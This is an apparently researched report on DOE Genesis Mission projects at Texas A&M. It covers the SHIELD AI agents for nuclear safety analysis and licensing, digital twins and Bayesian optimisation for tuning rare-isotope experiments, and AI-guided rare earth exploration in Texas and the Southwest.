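The team forecasts that halving the repetitive work will save 30% overall. This assumes that repetitive work makes up about 60% of the total and that everything else takes as long as before. That share is plausible for work that involves so much copying and formatting, but the university's descriptions of SHIELD do not include a measurement of it.

It also matters whether the forecast includes the time that engineers would spend checking the AI's work. The overall saving is the share of time that goes on repetitive tasks, multiplied by the cut in those tasks, minus any extra time for review. Some hypothetical figures show how sensitive the result is:

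| Repetitive share of the work now | Cut in repetitive work | Extra review, as a share of the original total | Overall saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | None | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 60% | 70% | 10% | 32% |
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 75% | None | 30% |

The forecast could still hold with some extra review if SHIELD achieved more than a 50% cut, and the team does say "at least". But if repetitive tasks take up only 40% of the time, eliminating half of them would save only 20% of the total, even if it added no other work.

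There is little published data on how much time AutoSAM saves. Abulawi and colleagues write that preparing a single model can take an analyst days to weeks, but the two works they cite for this are about mechanical assemblies and the simulation of living cells. They also don't report how long their own tests took with or without AutoSAM. The team will need much better figures for the DOE review of its Phase I award.

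Measuring the saving fairly will not be easy either. Engineers differ in speed, and someone who repeats an analysis will usually be faster the second time. With two companies and only a few analyses, a real 30% saving could be hard to distinguish from these differences. The team would also need to separate working hours from calendar time, because cutting an engineer's hours on an analysis by 30% will not bring the licence forward by 30% if the project is waiting for laboratory data or an answer from the NRC.

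### What it costs to check the output

In a DOE demonstration, Everstar, a company that makes AI tools for the nuclear industry, used its software to turn existing safety documents into a chapter of an NRC licence application. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the software produced 208 pages in about a day. DOE estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks.

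That is a large difference, but it compares only the time to write a first draft. An expert who reviewed the chapter called it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", an initial version that people would go on to revise. The report gave no figure for the time needed to finish it. At 15 minutes a page, one expert would need 52 hours to read and check the 208 pages once, which is more than a normal working week. Even so, the whole process could be much faster than before.

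The software had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. A hurried reader can confuse the two because both are ranges of temperature or pressure. A reactor can leave its normal range without being in danger, but exceeding a safety limit may damage it. Finding such a mistake takes someone who understands the design, and the DOE office behind the test expects experts to spend more time reviewing and less time drafting. The office also wants a separate tool to record and resolve discrepancies.

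SHIELD's logs could make this checking faster. If each number in a report links to the simulation or document it came from, the engineer can confirm it in seconds instead of searching for the source. The links won't help much with finding a wrong assumption or an accident that the analysis left out. Engineers who approve a hundred correct results in a row may also look less carefully at the next one. A trial could test for this by planting known errors in the output and counting how many the engineers catch.

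Some critics oppose any use of AI for this work. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that generative AI makes mistakes in licensing more likely, and cites research on the inaccuracy of language models. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also objects to the government's wider loosening of nuclear safety rules. Its worry about accuracy is reasonable, given the errors in the DOE test. But engineers also make mistakes when they copy numbers by hand, so the important comparison is how many errors remain after review with AI and without it. The AutoSAM tests did not measure either number.

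### The regulator's position

The NRC considers its current framework "generally sufficient" for AI in the activities it regulates, though more clarification or guidance may help in some areas, according to an NRC page last reviewed in November 2026. The agency began examining its regulations and more than 500 guides in 2023 and published the result in October 2024. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025) presented recommendations on developing the additional guidance, so the agency has treated this work as unfinished.

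The conclusion helps SHIELD because it suggests that a company could use the system without waiting for new rules. It is much less useful as a guide to what the NRC would accept. The assessment covered AI across the nuclear industry, including possible uses inside power plants, and its summary does not explain how an applicant should document a safety analysis prepared by an AI agent. The team behind the Everstar demonstration wanted a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing, which suggests that the team saw a need for clearer answers.

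The company that applies for a licence is responsible for what the application says, whether a person or a program wrote it. SHIELD's approvals therefore matter legally as well as technically. An engineer who signs off an analysis has to be able to defend it to the NRC, and saying that the software chose a value would be a weak defence. SHIELD also has an advantage over systems that predict safety results directly with AI, because its agents set up calculations for established physics codes. The NRC can examine the input and repeat the calculation without having to trust the language model.

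The NRC itself uses AI, including for reviewing complex licence applications, according to its page *Super Intelligence*. The page has that title because an executive order of 29 September 2026 led the agency to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Graham (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* that Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, said AI is shortening reviews. The NRC says AI supports its staff and does not replace professional judgment.

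Argonne is working on a further step, the Regulatory Context Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a system in which one AI agent represents the nuclear facility and another represents the regulator. The agents would handle some of the routine questions and answers between them. This could reduce the paperwork that Dave's slides identify. It could also make the review less independent if both sides relied on similar models, which may well overlook the same mistakes. Human reviewers on each side would be the main protection against this.

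Liu spoke about an AI testbed for small reactors at an NRC symposium in March 2025, and Westinghouse, one of the partners of Liu's group, described its own use of AI at another symposium a year later, according to the programmes in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Neither talk amounts to NRC approval, but the team would at least know whom to ask about the evidence the agency would want.

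### Prometheus

The Genesis Mission also includes a far larger reactor project than SHIELD, Idaho National Laboratory's $60 million Prometheus, which covers the design, licensing, manufacture, construction and operation of reactors. Its award was the largest of the first selection, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The money is spread over three years and depends on Congress, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). Prometheus would have at least 80 times as much federal funding as a Phase I project like SHIELD, or 20 times as much per year.

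Companies have promised Prometheus more than $200 million on top of this, including over $30 million in cash, with the rest in forms such as computers, software, data and staff support. Argonne is one of the project's four national laboratories, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus* lists both Oklo and Westinghouse as partners. It also lists four universities, but not Texas A&M. So all three of SHIELD's named partners are also working on a bigger project with some of the same aims.

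According to Argonne National Laboratory, Prometheus aims to make design and licensing ten times faster, while SHIELD forecasts a 30% saving in analysis and licensing work. SHIELD's forecast is much easier to believe, because a tenfold speedup means removing 90% of the time, which would be impossible if people still needed more than a tenth of the current total for judgement, review and waiting.

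Argonne says that its team on the larger project has cut an engineering analysis from days to hours and that an operating test reactor now contains AI-designed hardware. Idaho National Laboratory says that the team has built and validated an initial version of the platform and aims to put the main version into use by March 2027. The team also plans to publish its benchmarks and to measure every claimed gain against a baseline it recorded before using AI. SHIELD could usefully adopt the same practice, and perhaps the same benchmarks.

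Prometheus shares some of SHIELD's more distinctive features. It will produce licensing documents with traceable sources, and companies will be able to run it behind their own firewalls. If it works well, Oklo and Westinghouse might have little reason to adopt a separate university system. But the Prometheus team wants outside researchers to connect their tools to its platform, so SHIELD might do better as a component of Prometheus than as a rival. A tool that reliably prepares safety analyses for sodium-cooled reactors would be useful there even if somebody else supplied the surrounding software.

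Zaid Abulawi, the Texas A&M doctoral student and lead author on AutoSAM, worked on Prometheus as an intern at Idaho National Laboratory in the summer of 2026. He and Ndum spent the previous summer at Argonne, working on AI agents for reactor safety analysis. These internships give Liu's group some knowledge of what Prometheus needs, though they do not make Texas A&M a partner in the project.

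## Digital twins for precision nuclear physics experiments

Jonas Karthein's project, "Scalable Agentic Digital Twins for Autonomous Precision Facilities", aims to build a computer model that finds good settings for delicate equipment and an AI assistant that helps people operate the equipment. Karthein is a nuclear physicist who joined the Texas A&M faculty in 2025, according to the Karthein Lab. His project would use AI to help run live experiments, where a bad setting immediately wastes beam time. By contrast, Yang Liu's software would prepare documents and simulations, so engineers could catch its mistakes before anyone built a reactor.

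### Rare isotopes, ion traps and lasers

Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Most oxygen atoms have eight neutrons and are stable, but oxygen with far more or far fewer neutrons decays quickly, sometimes within a fraction of a second. Physicists study these short-lived forms, called rare isotopes, partly because many heavy elements formed from them in stars and stellar explosions.

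Facilities make rare isotopes by firing a particle beam at a target and separating the wanted atoms from everything else that comes out. Many of the most valuable isotopes are still available only at a few ions per day, Campbell writes in a thesis on measuring nuclear masses at the Facility for Rare Isotope Beams (FRIB) at Michigan State University. An ion is an atom or molecule with an electric charge, which allows physicists to steer it with voltages. The unwanted ions can outnumber the wanted ones by more than a million to one, according to Munoz, Ruiz-Arango and colleagues (2026) in *A Differentiable Surrogate for Loss-Dominated Ion Beam Transport*.

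An ion trap confines ions with electric and sometimes magnetic fields. In the type Karthein's group uses, ions fly back and forth between electrostatic mirrors. Lighter ions fly faster, so the ions separate by mass after many reflections. *Novel Background-Free, Agent-Driven, Ion-Trap Action Spectrometer for Radioactive Molecular Ions* (Schnoor, Rickey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group uses this separation. The trap first isolates one kind of molecule. Lasers then break some of the molecules apart, but only if the laser frequency matches one of the molecule's energy steps. Finally, the trap sorts the fragments. The sequence takes milliseconds and can detect a single ion. The group's first results are for SiO+, an ion of silicon and oxygen.

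Laser spectroscopy measures which frequencies of light an atom or molecule absorbs. These frequencies depend slightly on the size, shape, spin and magnetism of the nucleus, so physicists can use them to infer those properties. In the MIT apparatus that the project will use, one laser pulse excites an atom if the pulse's frequency matches one the atom absorbs. A second pulse removes the excited electron, and an electric field steers the resulting ion onto a counter. Physicists scan the first laser slowly across a range of frequencies and record the frequencies at which the count rises.

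Karthein's group wants to study oxygen first at Texas A&M. According to Moenter (2026) in *Laser Spectroscopy at the Cyclotron Institute*, oxygen is the only element with a full proton shell that nobody has yet measured precisely with laser spectroscopy. FRIB has approved an experiment on neutron-rich oxygen, and the Texas group hopes to measure neutron-deficient oxygen.

Karthein also studies radioactive molecules, because a single trapped molecular ion can be over a trillion times more sensitive than an atom to effects in the nucleus that break mirror symmetry, according to Karthein's abstract for *Trapped (Radioactive) Molecules*. The Department of Energy's *Precision Measurements of Radioactive Molecules for Fundamental Physics* describes the first precise measurements of a short-lived radioactive molecule, radium monofluoride. Those measurements also combined trapping techniques with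 lasers.

### Why beam time is scarce

A precision experiment can have well over 20 settings, including voltages, pressures and laser frequencies, which can all drift and which affect each other. If a physicist strengthens one electric lens, the beam reaches the next lens at a different angle, so that lens needs adjusting too. Texas A&M's College of Arts and Sciences writes that good settings depend heavily on the intuition of a few senior experts, and that manual tuning can take hours before an experiment collects any real data.

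Beam time costs from many hundreds of dollars to more than $10,000 an hour, and research groups compete for it. At ATLAS, Argonne National Laboratory's accelerator for nuclear physics, tuning can take a day or two, according to the laboratory's *The next frontier in nuclear physics*. Tuning RAISOR, a separator there that produces short-lived isotopes, takes two to three days, which the staff hope to cut to one or one and a half.

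Karthein told Texas A&M that if half of the "15-plus" precision nuclear physics facilities in the United States adopted the approach, they could recover more than $15 million of beam time a year, roughly 20 times the initial investment. That puts the investment at about $750,000, the maximum for a Phase I award, so his project was probably selected for close to that amount.

The estimate comes to about $2 million a year for each facility. At $10,000 an hour, a facility would need to save 200 hours, or just over eight days, which seems feasible if each experiment now loses a day or two. At $1,000 an hour, it would need to save 2,000 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of continuous running. The total therefore depends on the most expensive facilities taking part. The multiple of 20 also excludes the cost of Phase II and of installing the system at each facility.

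### Too little data for ordinary machine learning

Some large physics facilities produce millions of data sets a day. According to Karthein, a precision nuclear experiment runs only a few hundred campaigns in its lifetime, with a handful of data sets in each. Three hundred campaigns with five data sets each would give 1,500. An ordinary neural network needs many examples, spread across the conditions in which people will use it. For an experiment with 20 settings, testing every combination of one high and one low value for each setting would take more than a million trials, or four months of uninterrupted beam at ten seconds a trial.

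The sensors record far more than 1,500 numbers, but thousands of readings taken in one afternoon at nearly the same settings give little information about other settings.

The records are probably lopsided as well, because people abandon bad settings quickly and keep good ones. When Munoz and colleagues trained a model of an ion beam only on simulated settings that delivered ions to the end of the beamline, it lost much of its ability to distinguish good settings from bad ones at the early stages. A twin trained mainly on logs of successful experiments could have the same weakness.

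### What the twin would do

The twin has two functions. One is to learn how the equipment behaves, so that software can choose good settings for it "in seconds rather than hours". Moenter, a member of Karthein's group, showed an outline of the design in July 2026. A virtual half would contain simulations of the ion beam and of the spectrum, and a physical half would contain the sensors, controls and data collection. Four stages connect them, which would normally work like this:

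1. **State estimation.** The software uses the sensor readings to work out the present condition of the equipment, including things that no sensor measures directly, such as the shape of the beam between two detectors.
2. **Parameter update.** It adjusts the model until the model's predictions match the readings. If fewer ions arrive than expected, for instance, the cause may be a lens voltage that has drifted.
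3. **Prediction.** It searches the model for better settings, which uses no beam time.
4. **Action.** It proposes or applies the new settings, and the next readings show whether they worked.

The other function is an AI assistant that reads the machine's sensors, logbooks and manuals. It would suggest adjustments, warn of problems early and give a confidence level for each recommendation. For instance, it might detect that the pressure in a trap is rising slowly, find an old logbook entry about a similar rise, and suggest checking a valve before the run fails. Karthein hopes this will give newcomers access to veteran scientists' knowledge, so that graduate students could work at an expert's level from their first day.

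The assistant would work "always under human supervision", according to Texas A&M, so a person would decide whether to act on its advice. People would also choose the isotope, plan the measurement and judge the results.

The division is less clear for the automatic tuning. Nobody can sensibly approve every change if the software makes one every few seconds. In practice, a person could set the goal and a safe range for each voltage, let the software adjust the voltages within those ranges, and stop it if something looks wrong. That would still be far from the "autonomous" facilities in the project's title. *The Evolution of Digital Twins from Reactive to Agentic Systems* (San, Rasheed and colleagues, 2026) describes twins in general as evolving towards autonomy, and the project's title is best read as describing a direction of development.

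### The nine-month test

The team will spend Phase I testing the twin on two university set-ups: Karthein's ion trap in Texas and Ronald Garcia Ruiz's laser spectroscopy apparatus at MIT. Garcia Ruiz supervised Karthein's postdoctoral research, and they built parts of the MIT laboratory together.

The MIT apparatus appears to be CREMA, which Karthein and co-authors describe in *CREMA* (Pastrana Cruz, Wilkins et al., 2026). They built it because preparing a new measurement can take months, which is impractical at a shared facility. Seventeen voltages guide its beam and interact so strongly that the researchers considered manual tuning alone inefficient. They searched for good voltages in a simulation, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. Each simulation run took about 20 minutes, so a thousand runs in a row would take about two weeks. The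 researchers then tuned the real beamline section by section, starting from those settings. Their measurements of ordinary caesium agreed with earlier values, so the apparatus is ready for use.

If Phase I succeeds, the team would move on to three larger targets:

| Location | Leader of that part | Likely equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Argonne | Bernhard Maass | Not named |
| FRIB | Kei Minamisono | RISE, the laser spectroscopy experiment that CREMA mirrors |
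| Texas A&M | Dan Melconian | Experiments supplied by LSTAR, a new separator for rare isotopes |

The equipment in the table is partly inferred from the researchers' work. Melconian is developing LSTAR, which would send rare isotopes from one of the university's cyclotrons to the laser laboratory that Karthein's group is planning.

Two mathematicians at Argonne have the main computing roles. Ahmed Attia oversees the AI development, and Sven Leyffer manages the move to supercomputers. Abhishek Roy, a statistician at Texas A&M, will work with them on the digital twin and on predicting its errors. Karthein is responsible for combining the parts and testing them on the trap, and Garcia Ruiz for the fast physics models and the laser tests.

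The team also has an unfunded company partner, the Californian startup Gravistar USA. The university's main announcement did not mention Gravistar, but the startup could meet the Phase II requirement for a company if DOE accepts an unfunded partner.

The researchers plan a self-running demonstration on both campuses. DOE wants to know how much the AI adds, which a demonstration alone would not show. The team could measure this by letting an expert and then the digital twin tune the equipment, resetting it before each attempt. They would need to repeat the comparison on several days because the equipment drifts. An ordinary automatic optimiser would also be worth including, since other laboratories have already had good results with one.

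### Tuning with little data

The usual method for this is Bayesian optimisation, a way to find good settings when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. It needs no previous data. The software tries a few settings, fits a statistical model to the results, uses the model to choose the next setting, and repeats.

The statistical model is generally a Gaussian process. For any untried setting, it gives a best estimate of the result, called the mean, and an uncertainty. Both are based on the trials so far, and nearby trials count for more. How near a trial has to be depends on a number called the length scale. In a common version, results at two settings one length scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At three length scales the correlation is only 0.01, so a trial that far away barely helps, and the uncertainty is large if no trial is closer.

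The software then needs a rule for choosing the next setting. Suppose the best setting so far gets 60% of the ions through the beamline. The model predicts 62% for setting A, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and 58% for setting B, with an uncertainty of 8 points. A is almost certain to do better than 60%, but probably only by a little. B has a 40% chance of doing better, but it could do much better.

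A rule called expected improvement averages the possible gains and counts every failure as zero:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

μ is the predicted mean, σ is the uncertainty and b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. For A, z is 2 and the expected improvement is 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054, or about 2.0 percentage points. For B, z is −0.25 and the expected improvement is −2 × 0.401 + 8 × 0.387, or about 2.3 percentage points. The software therefore tries B, even though A has the higher predicted mean. Even if B turns out badly, the trial reduces the uncertainty about that region.

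This is only an illustration. Texas A&M has not named the search method that Karthein's team will use, and the MIT group's recent beamline model uses a different method from the one illustrated.

### What earlier tuning systems achieved

Physicists at FRIB used Bayesian optimisation on SECAR, a separator for studying nuclear reactions in exploding stars. In *Online Bayesian Optimization for a Recoil Mass Separator*, Miskovich, Montes and colleagues (2022) first used it to centre the incoming beam. A beam that passes off-centre through a focusing magnet moves sideways when the magnet's strength changes. The software measured how far the beam moved between four magnet settings and searched for the steering that minimised this movement. In one run, 16 trials reduced the movement from 7 mm to 0.2 mm. A typical optimisation took 20 to 40 minutes, compared with at least one to two hours by hand.

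The researchers then tried to narrow the beam at the slits that separate ions by mass. For caesium, the required slit width fell from 6.1 mm to 4.2 mm, which they report as a 32% reduction. For neon, it rose from 8.2 mm to 12.3 mm. They suspect that one of the magnet components the software adjusted also steered the beam. An optimiser can evidently end up with worse settings than those calculated from theory, so it should always compare its final settings with its starting ones. FRIB now uses AI-guided tuning and digital twins more widely, according to its *artificial intelligence* page.

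At TRIUMF, Canada's particle accelerator centre, Ghelfi, Katrusiak and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization for Ion Beam Centroid Correction*, compared the method with human operators. Both tried to get as many ions as possible through parts of a beamline:

| Beam | Section | Steering settings used by the software | Operators | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | First | 4 | 80% | 89% |
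| Lithium | Second | 17 | 98% | 95% |
| Lithium | Third | 4 | 98% | 91% |
| Lithium | Fourth | 7 | 86% | 75% |
| Neon | Ion source to accelerator | 10 | 85% | 95% |
| Carbon | Ion source to accelerator | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers conclude that the software can match or exceed expert operators, which it did in three of the six cases. Multiplying the four lithium results gives about 66% for the operators and 58% for the software, so the operators did better over the whole distance. The comparison is imperfect because slits had trimmed the operators' beam before the last three sections, though the researchers expected this to make no difference. The software took about as long as the operators, and its main benefit was to free them for other work.

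Human knowledge also improved the software's result. In the first lithium section, the software reached only 73% when it could adjust all the steering. The researchers knew that most ions were lost at a set of slits, so they limited the software to the four steering settings before the slits, and it reached 89%.

Ghelfi and colleagues found expected improvement unreliable because most settings let no ions through at all, and the rule gives little guidance there. They instead chose the setting with the highest upper confidence bound, the mean plus a multiple of the uncertainty. With a multiple of 2, setting A in the example above would score 64 and setting B would score 74, so this rule favours B by a much wider margin. They also put the method's practical limit at about 20 settings at once, and a machine like Karthein's can have well over 20.

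Argonne gets around this limit by tuning its nuCARIBU source of radioactive ions one section at a time, with two to nine settings in each. Lopez-Caceres (2026) reports in the *ORION* slides that the software typically needs about 100 ten-second trials, which take about 15 minutes. Overall, 50% of the ions get through, comparable to the result of expert tuning. In one example, the software also recovered by itself from two disturbances.

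These results suggest that the promise of "seconds rather than hours" will be hard to meet. Each trial on a real machine takes several seconds, because the equipment has to settle and the detectors have to collect enough ions. The twin could finish in seconds only by doing nearly all of its searching in the model and trying very few settings on the machine. At least where a laboratory already has software that finishes in 15 minutes, the twin should be compared with that software rather than with hours of manual work.

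### The MIT model of a beamline

Garcia Ruiz's group has built a model fast enough for this kind of search. Munoz and colleagues simulated a beamline with 22 adjustable voltages and trained neural networks on the results. One network predicts how many ions survive to each of ten points along the beamline. It multiplies the chances of surviving each stage, so if every stage lost 10% of the ions, about 35% would reach the end. Another network predicts the positions, directions and energies of the surviving ions.

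A single simulation takes about ten seconds, while the networks take milliseconds. The networks can also calculate how a small change in each voltage would affect the number of ions that get through. The software can therefore start from hundreds of different settings and adjust the voltages step by step in the direction that helps most. When the researchers checked its best setting in the full simulation, 19.2% of ions got through, compared with 16.7% for the best setting from their earlier search, a relative gain of 15%.

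To give the model enough data, the researchers simulated about 65,000 settings, more than 40 times the 1,500 data sets in the estimate above. Simulated data can make up for a lack of real data, but the model then inherits any errors in the simulation.

The study is also useful for designing an assistant that must state its confidence. When the search used a single network, it moved into regions with little training data, where the network predicted that nearly 23% of ions would get through but the simulation gave only 13% to 17%. The researchers then trained twelve networks on different samples of the data and averaged their predictions. Where there was little data, their predictions differed and the average fell, so the search stayed in better-known regions and the predictions were within about half a percentage point of the simulation. The simplest way to calculate 95% ranges for the number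 of surviving ions covered only 53% of the actual results, while a corrected method covered 96%.

All of this was done in simulation. The beamline in the study carries molecular ions to a cold gas cell, so it is not one of the project's two test set-ups. The group is now extending the model to those two. It describes the Genesis project as "ongoing", so work had evidently begun by October 2026.

It is unclear whether Karthein's award paid for the study. The acknowledgements list a Genesis Mission award by number without naming the project. According to MIT, Garcia Ruiz leads the university's part of Karthein's project and also leads his own Genesis project on quantum sensing. The award number could belong to either project. Karthein is not an author, but the researchers thank him for discussions. The study is closely related to his project, but it would be wrong to count it as a result of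 the Texas A&M award without better evidence.

### Language models as assistants

There is less evidence for the twin's second function. The closest example is ORION, the system Lopez-Caceres presented, which adds a small language model to the automatic tuning at nuCARIBU. The language model controls when tuning moves from one section of the beamline to the next and suggests good starting settings, while Bayesian optimisation still selects the voltages. The model runs offline on a laptop, which keeps the machine's data inside the laboratory. Lopez-Caceres reports successful live tests on three sections but does not compare the results with and without the language model.

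*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a more independent agent, which writes the code that controls an ion trap. A researcher asked it in one sentence to develop a way to cool two trapped ions with a laser. The agent reused this work when it was asked to scan a range of frequencies and to cool the ions further. But the researchers gave it the laser alignment, the magnetic field strength and approximate values for several settings. Karthein's assistant is supposed to find much of this kind of information in manuals and logbooks, which will be harder if they are incomplete or out of date.

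Karthein's group had already begun some of this work when it presented the SiO+ results in September. Schnoor and colleagues mention "ongoing efforts" to automate the trap with an agent-based twin but report no tuning results.

### The FRIB-Argonne project on whole accelerators

DOE also selected a larger digital-twin project that FRIB leads with Argonne. Karthein's twin would tune the experiment at the end of a beamline, while the FRIB-Argonne twins would model the accelerators and separators that supply the beam. Operators of these machines often have to adjust thousands of parameters when an experiment needs a different beam, according to FRIB (2026).

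The researchers will combine the known physics of accelerators with AI trained on data from the operating machines. They plan to test their digital twin on a 120-metre section of the FRIB accelerator, and in Phase II they would extend it to the whole of FRIB and ATLAS. They will also model separators, and Fernando Montes, a leading author of the SECAR study, is responsible for modelling that type of separator.

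An accelerator produces much more operating data than a precision experiment, so the FRIB-Argonne team has an easier data problem, though its machine is far bigger. The projects complement each other because a faster accelerator set-up is of limited use if the physicists then spend a day adjusting their lasers and traps, and vice versa. Since FRIB and Argonne are partners in both projects, sharing models or proposing a joint Phase II project would be fairly easy.

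The Argonne physicist Brahim Mustapha co-leads the other project. His team has a virtual model of ATLAS that operators can use for training and offline tests, but Mustapha (2026) wrote in a July abstract that multiple operational challenges remain before full autonomy and digital twin applications.

### Does a twin of one apparatus work on another?

Karthein's plan depends on moving the software from small set-ups to large facilities. Texas A&M calls the two test set-ups "exact replicas" of the Phase II targets, which should make the move easier. Pastrana Cruz and colleagues say more modestly that CREMA "mirrors the architecture" of RISE at FRIB, so that physicists can transfer methods and tools between them.

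Two machines built from the same drawings would not behave identically. At TRIUMF, steering mostly corrects for slightly misaligned parts and stray magnetic fields, and some of the misalignment comes from the building's floor settling over time. The drawings don't include these errors, and operators can't fully measure them. In an earlier TRIUMF project, an AI agent learned to tune a simulated beamline, but the researchers could not transfer it directly to the real one. Munoz and colleagues likewise call the gap between simulation and experiment their main remaining challenge.

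The team should be able to reuse its software, physics simulations and general approach, but it will probably have to adjust the settings and the trained model. Earlier studies support this. Ghelfi and colleagues found that one type of Gaussian process worked on every beamline they tried. At SECAR, however, the length scale and noise level varied between tunes and between places on the same beamline, so the software had to estimate them each time.

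A good compromise would be to start with the twin's prediction and correct it with a few real measurements. Another group at FRIB did something similar when it trained a neural network on past data to give Bayesian optimisation a better starting point. If the new machine differs from the old one mainly in a few misaligned parts, a handful of trials may be enough. If the twin is badly wrong, starting from its prediction could slow the search, because the software would first look in the wrong place.

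Radioactive beams are also a harder test than the stable ions the groups have used so far at MIT and Texas A&M. At a true transmission of 50%, random variation in the count adds an error of about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 ions and 5 points with 100. An error of 5 points would hide most of the improvements a tuning system makes. Stray radioactive ions can also build up in the equipment and add to the background, so every unnecessary trial makes the later measurement a little worse. Facilities often tune with a stable beam first for these reasons. The twin could do the same but would still have to allow for the differences between the two beams.

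The nine-month project can test part of this. An ion trap and a laser beamline are quite different, so getting the same software to work on both with modest changes would be good evidence that the approach is general. It would not show how well a twin transfers from a university laboratory to its counterpart at FRIB or Argonne. Karthein expects the approach to extend to X-ray sources, neutron sources and fusion facilities as well. The team plans to release its core tools as open-source software, so other laboratories could try them without waiting for Phase II, though each would have to build and calibrate a model of its own machine.

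## AI to find rare earth deposits in Texas and the Southwest

Nicholas Perez's project will use AI to look for rare earth deposits in Texas, the Southwest and the Colorado Mineral Belt, a diagonal strip of old mining districts across the Colorado Rockies. Like Jonas Karthein, Perez has little data. The region has few known rare earth deposits to train a model on, and researchers cannot get more examples by repeating an experiment.

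Texas A&M's College of Arts and Sciences names four other Texas A&M researchers on the team. Qian Yuan is in Perez's department, Geology and Geophysics. Siddharth Misra works in petroleum engineering, Jenny Qiu in mechanical engineering and Rubaya Pervin in ocean engineering. Maruti Mudunuru of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is also on the team. The college confirms that the project belongs to DOE's "Geological Finders/Keepers" focus area. Kung-Hui Chu's project is in the same area, so given DOE's limit on applications, the department presumably counted the university and TEES as separate institutions.

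The team will combine geological, geochemical, geophysical and satellite data to learn the conditions in which known deposits formed, then look for similar conditions elsewhere. Perez told Texas A&M University that the clues are "often scattered across many different types of data". The college describes what Karthein's team will do in nine months, but gives only this general aim for Perez's team. It doesn't say whether the team will map the whole region by the end of Phase I or only test the method on part of it.

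### How much the United States imports

Net imports met 67% of US demand for rare earth compounds and metals in 2025, up from 53% in 2024, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's (USGS) yearly minerals report. China supplied 71% of US imports of these materials from 2021 to 2024. Dependence on imports grew because demand tripled while domestic production of compounds and metals doubled. The demand figure is production plus imports minus exports, so some of the increase may be buyers building up stocks.

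The United States has plenty of ore by comparison, and its main shortage is in refining capacity. It mined about 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, 13% of the world total, and was a net exporter of mineral concentrates. Its reserves of 1.9 million tonnes would last about 37 years at that rate.

The shortage is worst for heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026) puts US import reliance for these at 100% every year from 2021 to 2025. The quantity was only about 100 tonnes in 2025, but China was the only recorded source of terbium, holmium and lutetium. In April 2025, China tightened its export controls on several heavy rare earths. The United States also imports all of its scandium and yttrium, according to *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*. A new deposit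 would therefore be worth much more to the country if it were rich in heavy rare earths.

### How the deposits form

Rare earth atoms don't fit easily into the crystals of most common minerals. As magma cools and crystals grow, the rare earths tend to stay in the remaining liquid, so the last part to solidify can be rich in them. Most deposits worth mining are in carbonatites, unusual rocks that form from magma and are made mainly of carbonate minerals, according to *Complex carbonate ore mineralogy in the Mountain Pass carbonatite* (2025). Mountain Pass, in California, is the most important US deposit, and its minerals contain mostly light rare earths.

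Hot fluids can also move and concentrate the metals. *Rare earth element-mineralized carbonatite in the Bear Lodge Alkaline Complex, USA* (2025) examines tiny pockets of fluid trapped in crystals to work out how this happened at a deposit in Wyoming. In warm, wet climates, weathering can concentrate rare earths near the surface by breaking down granite and leaving the metals attached to clay.

Perez's team is focusing on areas affected by the Laramide mountain-building period, which helped form the Rocky Mountains. It lasted from roughly 80 to 40 million years ago, when an oceanic plate slid under western North America at a shallow angle. The university does not explain in its announcement how this would have produced rare earth deposits, but two links are plausible. Fluids from the sinking plate could have altered the mantle above it, so that later melting produced magma richer in rare earths.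 Compression of the crust also created and reactivated faults, which could have let magma and hot fluids rise.

Both ideas have some support. *Zircon petrochronology fingerprints mantle sources of magmatic rare earth element deposits* (2026) reports that zircon crystals at Mountain Pass have a chemical signature like that of subduction, the sinking of one plate beneath another. But Mountain Pass is about 1.4 billion years old, so any subduction there happened long before the Laramide. The USGS associates ancient faults with deposits of rare earths and other critical minerals in a belt of igneous rocks in Texas.

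Slides from AIPG Texas (2026), the state section of a professional institute for geologists, date the volcanism of far West Texas to between 48 and 27 million years ago, mostly after the Laramide compression. The Laramide may have helped create the conditions for these deposits, but later magma brought the metals. A model that searched only for Laramide faults would probably flag far too much land, so the model would also need evidence of the later igneous rocks.

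Round Top, a mountain near Sierra Blanca in West Texas, is one known deposit from this later period. It is a laccolith, a dome that formed when magma pushed between layers of rock and solidified. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces Texas Semiconductor Innovation Fund Grant To USA Rare Earth* describes it as a source of heavy rare earths. Round Top isn't a carbonatite, so a model trained mainly on deposits like Mountain Pass could easily miss it.

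### What each kind of data shows

Geological maps show the type and age of surface rock and the location of known faults. Chemical analyses of rock and soil can detect rare earths or the "pathfinder" elements that often occur with them, such as thorium and niobium. But each sample covers only one spot, and explorers have taken many samples near places that already looked promising.

Gravity and magnetic surveys give information about deeper rock. Dense rock slightly increases the pull of gravity above it, while iron-bearing minerals such as magnetite disturb the magnetic field. The surveys can therefore detect a body of igneous rock under hundreds of metres of sediment. But a small shallow body and a large deep one can produce similar readings, so geologists need other evidence to interpret them.

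Satellite images capture differences in terrain, vegetation and surface features, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Harnessing AI to Find Critical Minerals*, which describes another Genesis Mission project. Sensors that record many narrow bands of light can identify minerals by the colours they absorb. This works best on bare ground, which is common in the Southwest, but the images can't show a completely buried deposit.

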